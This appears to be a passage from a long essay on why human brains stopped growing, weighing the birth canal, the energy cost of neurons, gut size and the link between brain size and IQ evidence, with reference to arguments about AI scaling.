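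They also questioned whether a wider pelvis would make walking harder. In the traditional account, hip joints set further apart make the muscles at the side of the hip work harder to stop the body tipping when one foot is off the ground. But in a study of 15 men and women, hip width did not predict the leverage these muscles had to overcome. Dunsworth and colleagues calculated that a human baby born with 40 percent of its adult brain size, like a chimpanzee, would need a pelvic inlet less than 3 centimetres larger. Some women already have pelvises that large. The calculation assumed a newborn brain of 640 millilitres, but 40 percent of the average adult brain is nearer 530, so the increase needed may be even smaller.

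If the metabolic hypothesis is right, a mother's energy use should approach a ceiling of about 2.1 times her basal rate towards the end of pregnancy, and she should go into labour when the needs of the fetus would take her past it. Cordey and colleagues point out that the evidence for this ceiling came from a single study of 12 British women. They combined 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries and found that, on average, energy use rose steadily through pregnancy without levelling off. In four of the studies, the average had passed 2.1 times the basal rate by week 36, yet none of the four reported that this had brought on early births. A group of Dutch women reached only 1.86 times the basal rate in late pregnancy, but the group did not have unusually long pregnancies.

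Fetal size is also a problem for the hypothesis. Cordey and colleagues calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks for its energy needs to reach the proposed ceiling, but the average newborn in these studies weighed 3.35 kilograms. Breastfeeding also takes more energy than pregnancy, so mothers can evidently supply more than a fetus demands.

This is strong evidence against a fixed energy ceiling that triggers labour. It is weaker evidence against any role for energy, because many of the studies were small and two lacked pre-pregnancy measurements, which Cordey and colleagues had to estimate from other women. Some researchers still give energy a role. *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy*, for example, treats the mother's metabolism and pelvis size as joint constraints on the timing of birth.

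### What keeps the canal narrow

If a larger birth canal would save lives, something must have kept one from evolving. In *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) defend the idea of an evolutionary compromise. They think Washburn was right about the conflict, but concede that humans did not solve it with shorter pregnancies.

Cordey and colleagues argue that critics of the traditional account were too quick to dismiss the idea that wider hips make walking take more energy. In a reanalysis of a computer model of the hip muscles, based on 23 women, they found that wider hips went with slightly higher energy use even after allowing for body mass, height and speed. The effect was weak, but evolution can act on weak effects over millions of years. They also note that one of the main experiments against the traditional account used young recreational runners, who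 are unlikely to include anyone with a pelvis badly suited to running. Their more basic objection is that most of these experiments concern the width of the pelvis, while Washburn was writing about the shortening of the hipbone, which made the canal shallower from front to back.

Walking may not be the only reason the canal is narrow. In an upright animal, the internal organs press down on the pelvic floor, a sheet of muscle and connective tissue across the bottom of the pelvis. Women with larger canals have a higher risk of incontinence and prolapse, in which organs slip down into the vagina. Pelvic size is only a minor cause of these disorders, as Grunstra and colleagues acknowledge, but before modern medicine some were probably severe or even fatal.

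Differences between the sexes also point to a compromise. The space in the pelvis that forms the birth canal in women is larger than the same space in men, even though women's bodies are smaller on average. Men and women share most of the genes that shape the skeleton, so if only childbirth mattered, selection for a roomier pelvis in women would have enlarged men's as well. Haeusler and colleagues therefore infer that something favoured a smaller pelvis in men. Dunsworth suggests instead that hormones and the size of women's pelvic organs produce the difference as the body develops. Grunstra and colleagues reply that genes partly control those hormones and the body's response to them, so both explanations could be true.

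In 2016, the biologist Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues proposed the cliff-edge model to explain why evolution has left so many births obstructed. In the model, a slightly larger newborn is slightly more likely to survive, until its head no longer fits and both mother and baby may die. The benefit of size therefore rises gradually and then drops suddenly, which is the cliff edge. Because heads and pelvises vary from one birth to the next, an average well back from the edge would be safest but would leave most babies smaller than they could safely have been. Selection instead keeps the average close enough to the edge that a few births go over it. Even a weak advantage for larger babies or narrower pelvises is enough to maintain a steady rate of obstructed labour.

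The model fits the medical evidence, though Grunstra and colleagues note that it is not a direct observation of evolution. It implies that the birth canal limits the size of newborns, so babies would probably have evolved to be larger if women could have had roomier canals without any disadvantage. This would not follow if the mother's energy supply limited babies to nearly the same size, because a larger canal alone would then make little difference. Grunstra and colleagues think that fetal size, canal size and the mother's investment of energy very likely evolved together.

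### Evidence from caesareans

Caesarean delivery lets a baby bypass the pelvis, so it might seem to provide a natural test. In *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation* (2024), Frémondière, Haeusler and colleagues studied 131 women who gave birth at a hospital in Marseille. Of these, 51 gave birth without instruments, 56 needed instruments, and 24 had caesareans because labour had stopped progressing. They took 17 measurements of each mother's pelvis and 19 of each baby.

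The front-to-back depth of the inlet was the most useful measurement for distinguishing the caesareans from the other births. Washburn thought upright walking had reduced this dimension, so the result supports his view of where the tight fit occurs. Using all the measurements, the researchers correctly classified 19 of the 24 caesareans but misclassified 31 of the other 107 births. The women were not typical of mothers, because doctors had ordered their pelvic scans for reasons such as a scarred uterus or a suspected mismatch.

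The study shows that the shape of the pelvis still affects how women give birth, but it reveals little about the limits on adult brains. A caesarean takes place after the baby's head has finished growing in the womb, so it does not make that baby's brain larger. Caesareans could have an effect over many generations, because babies with large heads and mothers with narrow canals now survive births that would once have killed them, and can pass on their genes. Grunstra and colleagues accept that modern obstetrics has relaxed this selection in rich countries.

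Any resulting change in brain size would be hard to detect. Caesareans have been common for only a few generations, and better living conditions can also make babies larger. The number of caesareans is a poor measure of mismatch, since surgeons also operate for other reasons, such as an abnormal fetal heart rate or a previous caesarean. Even if newborn heads became larger, adult brains might stay the same size.

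### Growth after birth

Most human brain growth happens after the baby has left the birth canal. If a newborn's brain is 28 percent of its adult size, the other 72 percent comes later. The human brain keeps growing at roughly its fetal rate for about the first year, whereas macaque brain growth slows at birth. By about seven months, a human baby's brain has reached 40 percent of its adult size, the share a chimpanzee has at birth.

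A limit on the size of the newborn's head therefore does not directly limit the adult brain. Suppose that no newborn could have a brain larger than 370 millilitres. If this were 25 percent of adult size instead of 28, the adult brain would be about 1,480 millilitres, and at 20 percent it would be 1,850. The pelvis would not have to change, provided that the brain grew faster or for longer after birth.

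The most serious objection is that growth before and after birth may be linked. If the same genes affect both, selection for larger adult brains would also tend to produce larger newborns, so the birth canal could indirectly limit adult brain size. Haeusler and colleagues cite some evidence for such a link from a comparison with seven other species of monkeys and apes, in which human newborns had exactly the brain size expected from adult brain size. But the larger-brained species had completed a smaller share of their brain growth at birth. That share can therefore fall as adult brains get larger, which would make the canal a weaker limit.

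The fossil record suggests that the canal did not determine adult brain size. Frémondière, Thollon and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern*, simulated births in three species of *Australopithecus*, which walked upright but had adult brains of only about 420 to 460 millilitres. They combined seven reconstructions of fossil pelvises with newborn brains of 110, 145 and 180 grams. The largest is roughly what we would expect if *Australopithecus* had developed like a typical primate, and the smallest if it had developed like a human. Heads with 180-gram brains got stuck every time. Most heads with 145-gram brains could pass through the bones, but none left enough room for the soft tissue that lines the canal. Heads with 110-gram brains had enough room in five of the seven reconstructions.

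If these simulations are right, the tight fit existed before brains became large, and the human pattern of growth after birth may have as well. Brains then roughly tripled in size, and the canal also grew. The fossil inlets measured 72 to 89 millimetres from front to back, compared with 116 in the average modern woman's pelvis that the researchers used. The fossils are damaged, and researchers disagree about how to reconstruct them. In two of the reconstructions, even the smallest heads did not have enough room, so those reconstructions may be too narrow. But the broader point depends less on the details of the simulations, because human ancestors walked upright long before most of the growth in brain size.

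The birth canal also doesn't seem to have limited the brain to its present size. Pleistocene humans had larger brains on average than people today, and Neanderthals had large brains even though their inlets were no larger in proportion than ours. The canal probably limits the size of a newborn's head, and it may have made larger brains harder to evolve. But it is unlikely to have prevented them by itself, because so much of the brain's growth could happen after birth, as long as parents could provide the care and energy that a child with a larger brain would need.

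## How far did energy limit the human brain?

A brain that does most of its growing after birth can avoid the limits of the pelvis, but it still needs food. Each extra neuron uses a little more energy every day for life. Unlike the pelvis, food sets no fixed maximum size, because an animal that finds more of it can support more neurons. Whether energy limited brain size therefore depends on how hard food was to get and what else the body could have done with it.

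### The brain's energy budget

The adult human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's resting energy, more than double the roughly 9 percent usual in other primates, according to *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, 2012). The whole body uses about 100 watts, or 2,000 kilocalories a day, according to the magazine Nautilus, so the brain runs on roughly 20 watts.

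Most of this energy goes to moving ions, which are electrically charged atoms. A neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane by pumping sodium ions out and potassium ions in. When it fires an electrical spike, channels in the membrane open and ions rush through, and the pumps then restore the balance. Kuzawa and Blair (2019), in *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity*, estimate that these spikes use roughly half the brain's energy. Much of the rest goes to synapses, where a chemical from one neuron opens channels in the next, and to upkeep, such as maintaining the voltage of neurons that are not firing.

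Some neurons use much more energy than others. According to *From fossils to mind*, the cerebellum contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but uses about 10 percent of its energy, while the cortex has about 20 percent of the neurons and uses nearly 60 percent of the energy. On these figures, the average cortical neuron uses about 24 times as much energy as the average neuron in the cerebellum.

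Because spikes use so much energy, most neurons have to be quiet most of the time. If the average neuron fires once a second and these spikes use half of the brain's 20 watts, then firing every neuron at Bostrom's maximum of 200 times a second would take 2,000 watts for the spikes alone, or 20 times as much as the whole body uses. With the power actually available for spikes, only one neuron in 200 could fire at full speed at any moment, and the others would have to be silent. The true average rate varies across the brain, but the energy supply would be tight at any plausible rate. Energy therefore limits how often neurons can fire as well as how many of them an animal can have.

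### The cost of a child's brain

Anthropologists had long suspected that human children grow slowly because their brains use so much of their energy. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) tested this by combining two existing sets of brain scans. PET scans measured how quickly each gram of brain tissue took up glucose at different ages, and MRI scans measured the brain's size. From these, the researchers calculated the brain's total glucose use from birth to adulthood and compared it with the body's energy needs.

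A newborn's brain is very large for its body, but the brain's share of the body's resting energy use peaks later, in early childhood. The share rises from 52.5 percent in boys and 59.8 percent in girls at birth to about 66 percent. At this peak, the brain uses about 43 percent of all the energy a child needs in a day, including energy for activity. A five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's, according to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014). By this age the brain has almost finished growing, and its high energy use comes mainly from its synapses, which outnumber those in an adult brain.

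Kuzawa and colleagues found that body growth slows as the brain's demand for energy rises, and is slowest when demand peaks, at about age four. Growth then speeds up as demand falls, until puberty. This suggests that the body frees energy for the brain by postponing growth.

The PET data came from only 29 children and 7 adults, because researchers cannot justify exposing healthy children to radiation. Doctors had referred these patients for medical reasons, although their scans showed no obvious abnormalities. Kuzawa and Blair report that a later study of blood flow also found a peak in early childhood. The link with growth is less certain, because it comes from averages at each age rather than from following individual children. Slow growth may also have other advantages, such as keeping children small so that they need less food while they learn. Whatever the reason for slow growth, a young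 child cannot gather enough food to fuel such a brain, so adults have to provide it.

### How many hours can an ape spend eating?

To estimate the largest brain a primate could sustain on raw food, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel compared the energy a primate needs each day with the energy it can eat in the hours available.

The energy a mammal needs has two parts, one for the body and one for the brain. By Kleiber's law, the body uses about 70 × M⁰·⁷⁵ kilocalories a day at rest, where M is its mass in kilograms. The brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, an average Herculano-Houzel had earlier found in both rodents and primates. For a human brain with 86 billion neurons, this comes to 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts, slightly above the usual estimate.

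The researchers estimated how fast 11 non-human primate species, from marmosets to gorillas, take in energy by dividing the energy each species should need in a day by the hours it spends feeding. Intake came to about 25 × M⁰·⁵²⁶ kilocalories an hour, where M is body mass in kilograms. Larger animals therefore eat faster, but their intake rises less than their needs do. Doubling an animal's mass raises its hourly intake by 44 percent and its body's needs by 68 percent.

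An animal can survive if its intake covers both its body and its brain. The limit is where the two sides are equal:

H × 25 × M⁰·⁵²⁶ = 70 × M⁰·⁷⁵ + 6 × N

Here H is the number of hours the animal feeds each day and N is its number of neurons in billions. For any given H, one body mass allows the most neurons. A smaller animal eats too slowly to support that many, and a larger one needs too much of its food for the rest of its body.

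| Hours of feeding a day | Most neurons possible | Body mass at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

Gorillas feed for nearly 8 hours a day on average and sometimes for close to 10. They usually stop during heavy rain but start again if it lasts more than two hours, which suggests that they have little time to spare. Orangutans lose weight when food is scarce. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel infer that great apes cannot keep feeding for much more than 8 hours a day over long periods. A gorilla whose brain made up 2 percent of its body mass, as a human's does, would need another 122 billion neurons and an extra 2 hours and 12 minutes of feeding a day.

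By the same formula, a 60-kilogram person on an ape's diet would need about 1,510 kilocalories a day for the body and 516 for the brain. At about 218 kilocalories an hour, that would take 9.3 hours of eating a day. With a chimpanzee's 28 billion neurons, the same person would need only 7.7 hours. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimate that *Australopithecus* needed a little over 7 hours, and that *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago and had perhaps 62 billion neurons, needed more than 8. They conclude that *Homo erectus* probably escaped the limit by cooking. Cooked food is easier to chew and yields more energy, and it would also have freed time for activities that made a larger brain useful.

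The model's predictions match the reported feeding times of baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had used reported feeding times to estimate how fast primates eat. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that this estimate comes from primates that live largely on plants and fruit, so it ignores the meat and fat that early humans may have eaten. National Geographic points out that gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which take longer to provide the same energy, and that this alone might explain why their brains are not larger.

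The model gives good reason to think that an ape could not feed a human brain while living like an ape. It is less useful for working out which change in diet made the difference. It also doesn't explain why human brains stopped at 86 billion neurons, since by its estimates an animal that can feed for ten hours a day could support 113 billion, even on raw food.

### A smaller gut

Humans may also have saved energy elsewhere in the body. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that a smaller gut freed energy for the larger brain. As *Brains and guts in human evolution* explains, brain tissue uses over 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, yet mammals with relatively large brains do not have higher resting metabolic rates. This suggests that some other organ must use less. Gut tissue also uses a lot of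 energy, and humans have a small gut for a primate of their size.

A small gut needs food that is rich and easy to digest, so the hypothesis also requires a better diet. *Effects of brain evolution on human nutrition and metabolism* (2007) offers some support, reporting that primates with better diets tend to have larger brains for their body size. But a better diet could have allowed both a larger brain and a smaller gut, even if the brain did not depend on energy saved by the gut.

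If the trade-off is general, other mammals with large brains should have small guts. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) tested this with organ measurements from 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and did not find the expected relationship. *Big brains explained* (Potts, 2011), a commentary on the study, notes that the typical trade-off in mammals is between brain size and fat reserves. Humans don't fit that pattern, since they have both large brains and more than twice as much body fat as chimpanzees. The fat may help keep the brain supplied when food runs short.

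The trade-off with the gut does seem to exist in some fish. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) found that cichlids with larger brains had smaller guts. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) found that guppies bred for large brains had smaller guts than those bred for small brains. The large-brained guppies did not compensate by being keener to feed or better at digesting their food.

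In *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a higher energy budget leads to a larger brain by comparing lines of mice bred for high and low resting metabolic rates. The high-rate mice had larger guts and did better on cognitive tasks, but their brains were not larger. This shows that extra energy will not enlarge the brain by itself. Nobody had selected these mice for intelligence, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a larger brain helped them to survive.

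### A larger energy budget

The expensive-tissue hypothesis assumes that humans did not have much more energy to use than other apes, but better measurements have since cast doubt on this. Researchers can now estimate an animal's total energy use by giving it water that contains heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. Researchers use the difference between the two rates of loss to estimate how much carbon dioxide the animal has produced and, from that, how much energy it has used. Humans use more energy for their size than any other great ape. After adjusting for body size and activity, they use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos.

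In *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*, Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024) estimate that the larger human brain requires about 200 to 300 kilocalories a day. They also compared the energy use of several species with the amount expected for a mammal of the same size, body composition and climate. Chimpanzees used 96 percent of the expected total. Their resting energy use was 48 percent higher than expected, but they used only about half the expected amount on physical activity. Chimpanzees therefore seem to offset their high resting energy use by moving very little.

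The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, used 64 percent more energy at rest than expected and 24 percent more on activity. Yegian and colleagues suggest that sweating and the loss of fur helped humans escape the trade-off, because an animal that burns more energy in a hot climate has to get rid of more heat. The comparison is imperfect because the chimpanzees lived in zoos and sanctuaries, and the researchers estimated the Hadza's resting energy use from body measurements. But even if wild chimpanzees were 50 percent more active than captive ones, they would use only 74 percent of the expected energy on activity.

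Humans must also find this extra energy. Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021), in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, found that humans get about as much food as other apes for each calorie they spend looking for it. They had expected that tools and efficient walking had reduced the energy needed to obtain food. Hadza men spend about 709 kilocalories a day on getting food, compared with 152 to 293 for male great apes. Humans do need less time, however. Other great apes spend 7 to 8 hours a day on getting and eating food, while the hunter-gatherers in 14 societies averaged about 4.5 hours and obtained some 729 kilocalories an hour.

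At that rate, an adult can get the brain's 516 kilocalories in about 43 minutes, compared with nearly two and a half hours on the ape diet in the feeding model. But adults also have to feed children. A 40-year-old Hadza man brings in about twice as much energy as he uses, and a male chimpanzee would have to forage for 14.3 hours a day to do the same. Hunters often come home with nothing, so Kraft and colleagues argue that this way of life is possible only when people share food.

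Aiello (2025), in *The Homo erectus Female Revisited*, explains why sharing food may have been necessary for brains to grow. Primates with relatively large brains take longer to mature and have fewer young. By one estimate, a human ancestor living like an ape would have reproduced too slowly to maintain its numbers once its brain reached 600 to 700 millilitres. Chimpanzee mothers give birth about every five and a half years, and human foragers about every three. In Aiello's model, a *Homo erectus* mother on the chimpanzee schedule would have used about two-thirds more energy between births than one on the human schedule. Shorter gaps reduce the energy a mother uses on each child but leave her with several dependent children at once, so other people have to help feed them.

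Aiello helped devise the expensive-tissue hypothesis, but she now describes a broader change in which diet, hunting, food sharing and brain size probably developed together. This account is more convincing than one based on the gut or cooking alone, but it makes it hard to tell whether extra food caused brains to grow or larger brains helped people get extra food.

### Was energy a binding limit?

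Energy probably limited brain size in apes and early human ancestors. With only a few more hours available for feeding, they could not have supported a much larger brain without changing how they lived. Human ancestors did change, and their brains grew well past the size an ape's way of life could support.

For later foragers, the energy needed for a larger brain was more of a burden than a barrier. A brain 10 percent larger would have used about 52 more kilocalories a day, which an average hunter-gatherer could obtain in a little over four minutes. Pleistocene humans did sustain brains about 13 percent larger than the modern average. But food was harder to obtain in bad seasons, when even a small extra need could have been fatal, and the burden would have been greater for children. If the brain uses 43 percent of a child's energy, a brain that used 10 percent more would raise the child's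 total needs by about 4 percent. Evolution would have favoured a larger brain only if its benefits outweighed this burden. Brains might therefore have grown larger if food had been easier to obtain, but food shortages did not make larger brains impossible.

Farming offers a rough test of whether energy limited brain size. In the societies that Kraft and colleagues compared, people who grew crops in small gardens obtained about three times as much energy per hour as hunter-gatherers. Yet brains have not grown since farming began about 12,000 years ago. People had more children and lived in denser populations, so the extra food may not have left each person better fed. Yegian and colleagues note that energy was limited for most humans until recently. Twelve thousand years is also a short time for brain evolution, so the lack of growth is only weak evidence that energy had stopped limiting brain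 size.

In rich countries today, cheap food has made a larger brain much easier to fuel. Americans spend about 240 kilocalories a day less on physical activity than Hadza of the same size, according to Yegian and colleagues. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, that would fuel another 40 billion neurons, almost half as many as a human brain has. But adults who eat more than they need put on fat instead of growing larger brains, and cheap food does not guarantee that evolution will favour larger ones.

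## Why did human brains stop growing?

The narrow birth canal and the shortage of food made larger brains harder to evolve, but neither made them impossible. Growth may have stopped because the disadvantages of a larger brain had become too great, or because a larger brain no longer brought much benefit. The second premise of the argument is that the disadvantages stopped it. If larger brains had instead stopped being useful, AI would gain much less from escaping biological limits.

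### Costs and benefits

Natural selection enlarges an organ as long as individuals with a slightly larger one leave more surviving children. A bigger brain may help people find food or make allies, but it also uses energy that the body could have spent on fighting infection or building muscle. Growth stops when a slight further increase would do as much harm as good. We can't tell from the brain's final size whether the harms had risen or the benefits had fallen.

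The table shows the benefit and cost of each 100-millilitre increase in brain size for two imaginary species, measured in surviving children per thousand parents. Costs rise steeply for one species, while benefits shrink for the other.

| Step in brain size | Steep costs: benefit | Steep costs: cost | Fading benefits: benefit | Fading benefits: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 to 1,200 ml | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
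| 1,200 to 1,300 ml | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 1,300 to 1,400 ml | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,400 to 1,500 ml | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,500 to 1,600 ml | 5 | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Both species stop at 1,300 millilitres, because the next step would lose them more children than it adds. Suppose food becomes plentiful and every loss falls by half. The species whose losses rise steeply grows its brain to 1,500 millilitres, since the last step now loses 4.5 children per thousand parents and adds 5. The species whose benefits fade reaches only 1,400. If the losses disappeared altogether, the first species would keep growing its brain for as long as each step added 5 children. The second would stop at 1,500, having gained a total of just 4 children per thousand parents from the two extra steps.

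AI developers are in a similar position to a species that no longer faces the biological burdens of a larger brain. Yudkowsky distinguishes the extra thinking that a larger brain provides from the extra surviving children that better thinking produces. Von Neumann, for instance, was a brilliant mathematician but had only one child. If the benefits of larger brains faded because extra tissue added little ability, that would be bad news for anyone hoping to improve AI by making it larger, but developers would have no reason to worry if extra tissue still added ability and ability had merely stopped helping people raise children.

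### What past growth shows

Yudkowsky reasons that because the body can use energy in any organ, an extra unit should add about as many surviving offspring in the brain as in the immune system when a species is close to equilibrium. If it added more in the immune system, selection would shift energy there until the two gains were about equal.

Yudkowsky's comparison with household lighting implies that brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient if more thinking had been worth little. They might also have shrunk if one part of the brain had been very hard to enlarge, because savings in the other parts would then have added little thinking. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that enlarging them still improved thinking significantly, and that better thinking still led to significantly more offspring.

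Yudkowsky does not claim to know how much size adds by itself. He thinks the brain's algorithms were improving at the same time, so the total gain in intelligence doesn't show how much came from size. He still thinks the evolutionary record counts against the view that each gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. Human ancestors improved their algorithms for millions of years, and their brains had to grow only about fourfold rather than a hundredfold.

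One weakness in this reasoning is that brains could also have grown because food became easier to get, even if their algorithms stayed the same. Another is that returns could have been high for most of human evolution but low by the end, and we would expect brains to stop growing if returns had fallen.

The pace of growth suggests that the benefits of a larger brain only slightly exceeded the costs for most of that time. Brains grew from about 450 millilitres to about 1,500 in roughly two million years. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is an average increase of about 0.0015 percent in each of 80,000 generations. People in the same generation commonly differ in brain size by 10 percent, so strong and steady selection could have acted much faster. Tattersall and colleagues stress that growth was irregular, so selection may have been strong for short periods, though it must have been weak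 on average.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the birth canal explains the halt. The birth canal would explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a head would make its owner superintelligent. But many people have larger heads than average, and their mothers usually survived the birth. He infers that recent human evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains. The benefits of a larger brain may even have levelled off so much that better algorithms now lead to smaller brains.

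### Neanderthals

Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than people living today. Tattersall and colleagues give an average of 1,415 millilitres from 25 skulls, compared with 1,330 for living humans. Brains also grew independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, so whatever made larger brains worthwhile was not unique to our ancestors.

Neanderthals seem to have gained their extra size after birth. *Neandertal babies were a lot like ours — but didn't stay that way* (Metcalfe, 2026) reports that their newborns were about as large as ours but developed faster through infancy. This is further evidence that the birth canal did not set adult brain size.

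A larger brain gave Neanderthals no obvious advantage. They lived across Eurasia for more than 300,000 years, then vanished within a few thousand years of modern humans arriving, according to Cottier (2026), in *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*. Some researchers had inferred from the shape of their skulls that they had poor language and planning abilities. Cottier describes a new analysis of similar evidence, which found that the sizes of several brain regions overlapped with ours and that Neanderthals' range of intelligence probably did too. Neither view suggests that their extra brain tissue made them more intelligent than we are. But the difference in brain size was only 6 percent, and other differences between the two species could easily hide any effect it had.

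### Have human brains shrunk?

Pleistocene members of our species had brains about 13 percent larger than today's average, and Tattersall and colleagues call the decline since then dramatic. They suggest that humans began to think in symbols, probably after inventing language, and that this new way of thinking departed from the long trend towards larger brains. If so, people came to think better with less brain tissue, which would fit Yudkowsky's suggestion that the benefits of size have levelled off.

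Other researchers doubt that brains have shrunk. In 2022 Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data behind a claim that brains had become smaller about 3,000 years ago and found no such decline. The Pleistocene average in Tattersall and colleagues' figures comes from only 29 skulls, and the people whose skulls survived may not have been typical. Even a real decline might not have been genetic, since farming populations often had poor diets and small bodies.

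Skulls can change size faster than genes can. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* (DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues, 2024) compared brain scans of 3,226 people from a long-running study of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, and their descendants. The volume inside the skull, excluding the part that holds the cerebellum, averaged 1,234 millilitres in people born in the 1930s and 1,321 in people born in the 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent. Most of the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for height. They attribute it mainly to better health, education and living conditions early in life.

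Children born in the 1970s had more secure food and better medical care than children born in the 1930s, and their skulls grew 7 percent larger. This comparison is a partial test of what happens when biological limits relax, and the birth canal did not prevent the increase. If better conditions can produce this much growth in forty years, worse conditions might account for a good part of the earlier decline.

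It is less clear that the younger group had more capacity for thinking. Their white matter, which is mostly the brain's wiring, was 7.7 percent larger, but their cortical grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons, was only 2.2 percent larger, and that trend could have been due to chance. The cortex had about 15 percent more surface area but was also 21 percent thinner. DeCarli thinks the folds have become deeper and the neurons better connected, an idea that still needs testing, according to Alzforum's *Could Bigger, More Complex Brains Explain Decreasing Dementia Incidence?*

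Age also complicates the comparison, because people born in the 1930s were about 70 when scanned and those born in the 1970s were about 46. Brain tissue shrinks with age, though the skull does not. When DeCarli and colleagues compared only people aged 55 to 65, those born in the 1950s still had larger skulls than those born in the 1940s, by 1.7 percent, but the differences in grey and white matter were too small to be statistically reliable. Most participants were white, healthy and well educated. The study also shows how individuals respond to better conditions, whereas the second premise is about what selection would have favoured over thousands of generations.

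### Brain size and test scores

Comparisons between living people show more directly whether extra brain tissue adds ability. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies covering more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. This means that differences in brain volume account for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. Different ways of analysing the data gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. The first study to use MRI scans had reported 0.51, but later, larger studies found much weaker links.

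Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, argue that larger brains probably raise intelligence. Something else, such as good nutrition in childhood, could increase both brain size and IQ, but they point out that the two are also correlated within families, so a sibling with a larger brain tends to have a higher IQ.

Their other evidence comes from genetics. If brain size affects intelligence, then gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ. Variants that raise IQ need not enlarge the brain, because they could work in other ways, such as by improving synapses. One study identified 24 places in the genome with clear effects on brain volume, and at all 24 the variant associated with a larger brain was also associated with a higher IQ. Of 243 places with clear effects on IQ, only 62 percent had a matching effect on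 brain volume. The pattern has weakened as larger studies have found more variants, and Lee and Morris suspect that intelligence depends on something correlated with brain volume, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions, rather than on volume itself.

Differences between men and women support this suspicion. In the Framingham data, the volume inside women's skulls was about 155 millilitres less than in men's, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports very small or no differences in average intelligence between the sexes. Women's brains must make up for their smaller size in some other way.

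We can roughly estimate the benefit of a larger brain from the correlation between brain size and IQ, which is 0.24. Brain size has a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread around the average) of about 10 percent, and IQ has one of 15 points, so a brain 10 percent larger goes with an IQ about 3.6 points higher. A forager would have to find another 52 kilocalories a day to feed it. The benefit and the extra food are both modest, and this doesn't suggest that extra brain tissue had become useless.

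Doubling the brain's size would increase it by ten standard deviations, which at the same rate would add 36 IQ points. But nobody has a brain that large, so we can't tell whether the rate would hold. The estimate also leaves out most of what makes people differ in intelligence.

### Elephants and whales

No general biological barrier stops mammals from evolving brains larger than our 1.3 litres. An elephant's brain weighs about two and a half times as much as a human's, and a sperm whale's about five times as much. However, most of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. The AI researcher Carl Shulman suggests that these neurons may control its trunk, and he adds that blue whales need much larger brains than ours to get close to the human number of neurons (Shulman and Yudkowsky).

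An elephant could easily supply the energy for a human brain. It weighs about 40 times as much as a person and, by Kleiber's law, uses about 16 times as much energy at rest. A brain that takes 20 percent of a person's resting energy would therefore take little more than 1 percent of an elephant's. If energy were all that kept other animals from human-level intelligence, large animals should have reached it first.

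Shulman's explanation is that elephants and whales gain less from being clever. He cites claims that the correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but about 0.2 for simple manual jobs. He guesses by analogy that the figure might be 0.1 or 0.05 for an animal that has no hands, or that spends its life grazing or filtering tiny prey from seawater. The underlying point is reasonable even though those last numbers are guesses, because a whale could not build a furnace even if it understood metallurgy.

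Primates may also have gained more ability from each extra gram of brain, because their neurons are more densely packed. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has more than three times as many cortical neurons as the 76-gram brain of a capybara, a giant rodent.

### Diminishing returns inside the brain

A brain might also become less efficient as it grows. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, who studies how neurons encode information, told Scientific American that "it is very likely that there is a law of diminishing returns" to adding brain cells.

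One reason is that signals in a larger brain have further to travel along axons, the long fibres that connect neurons. A thicker axon carries signals faster, but doubling its width doubles the energy it uses and increases the signal's speed by only about 40 percent. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, a signal would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, so the axon would have to be four times as thick. The axon would also be twice as long, so it would use about eight times as much energy.

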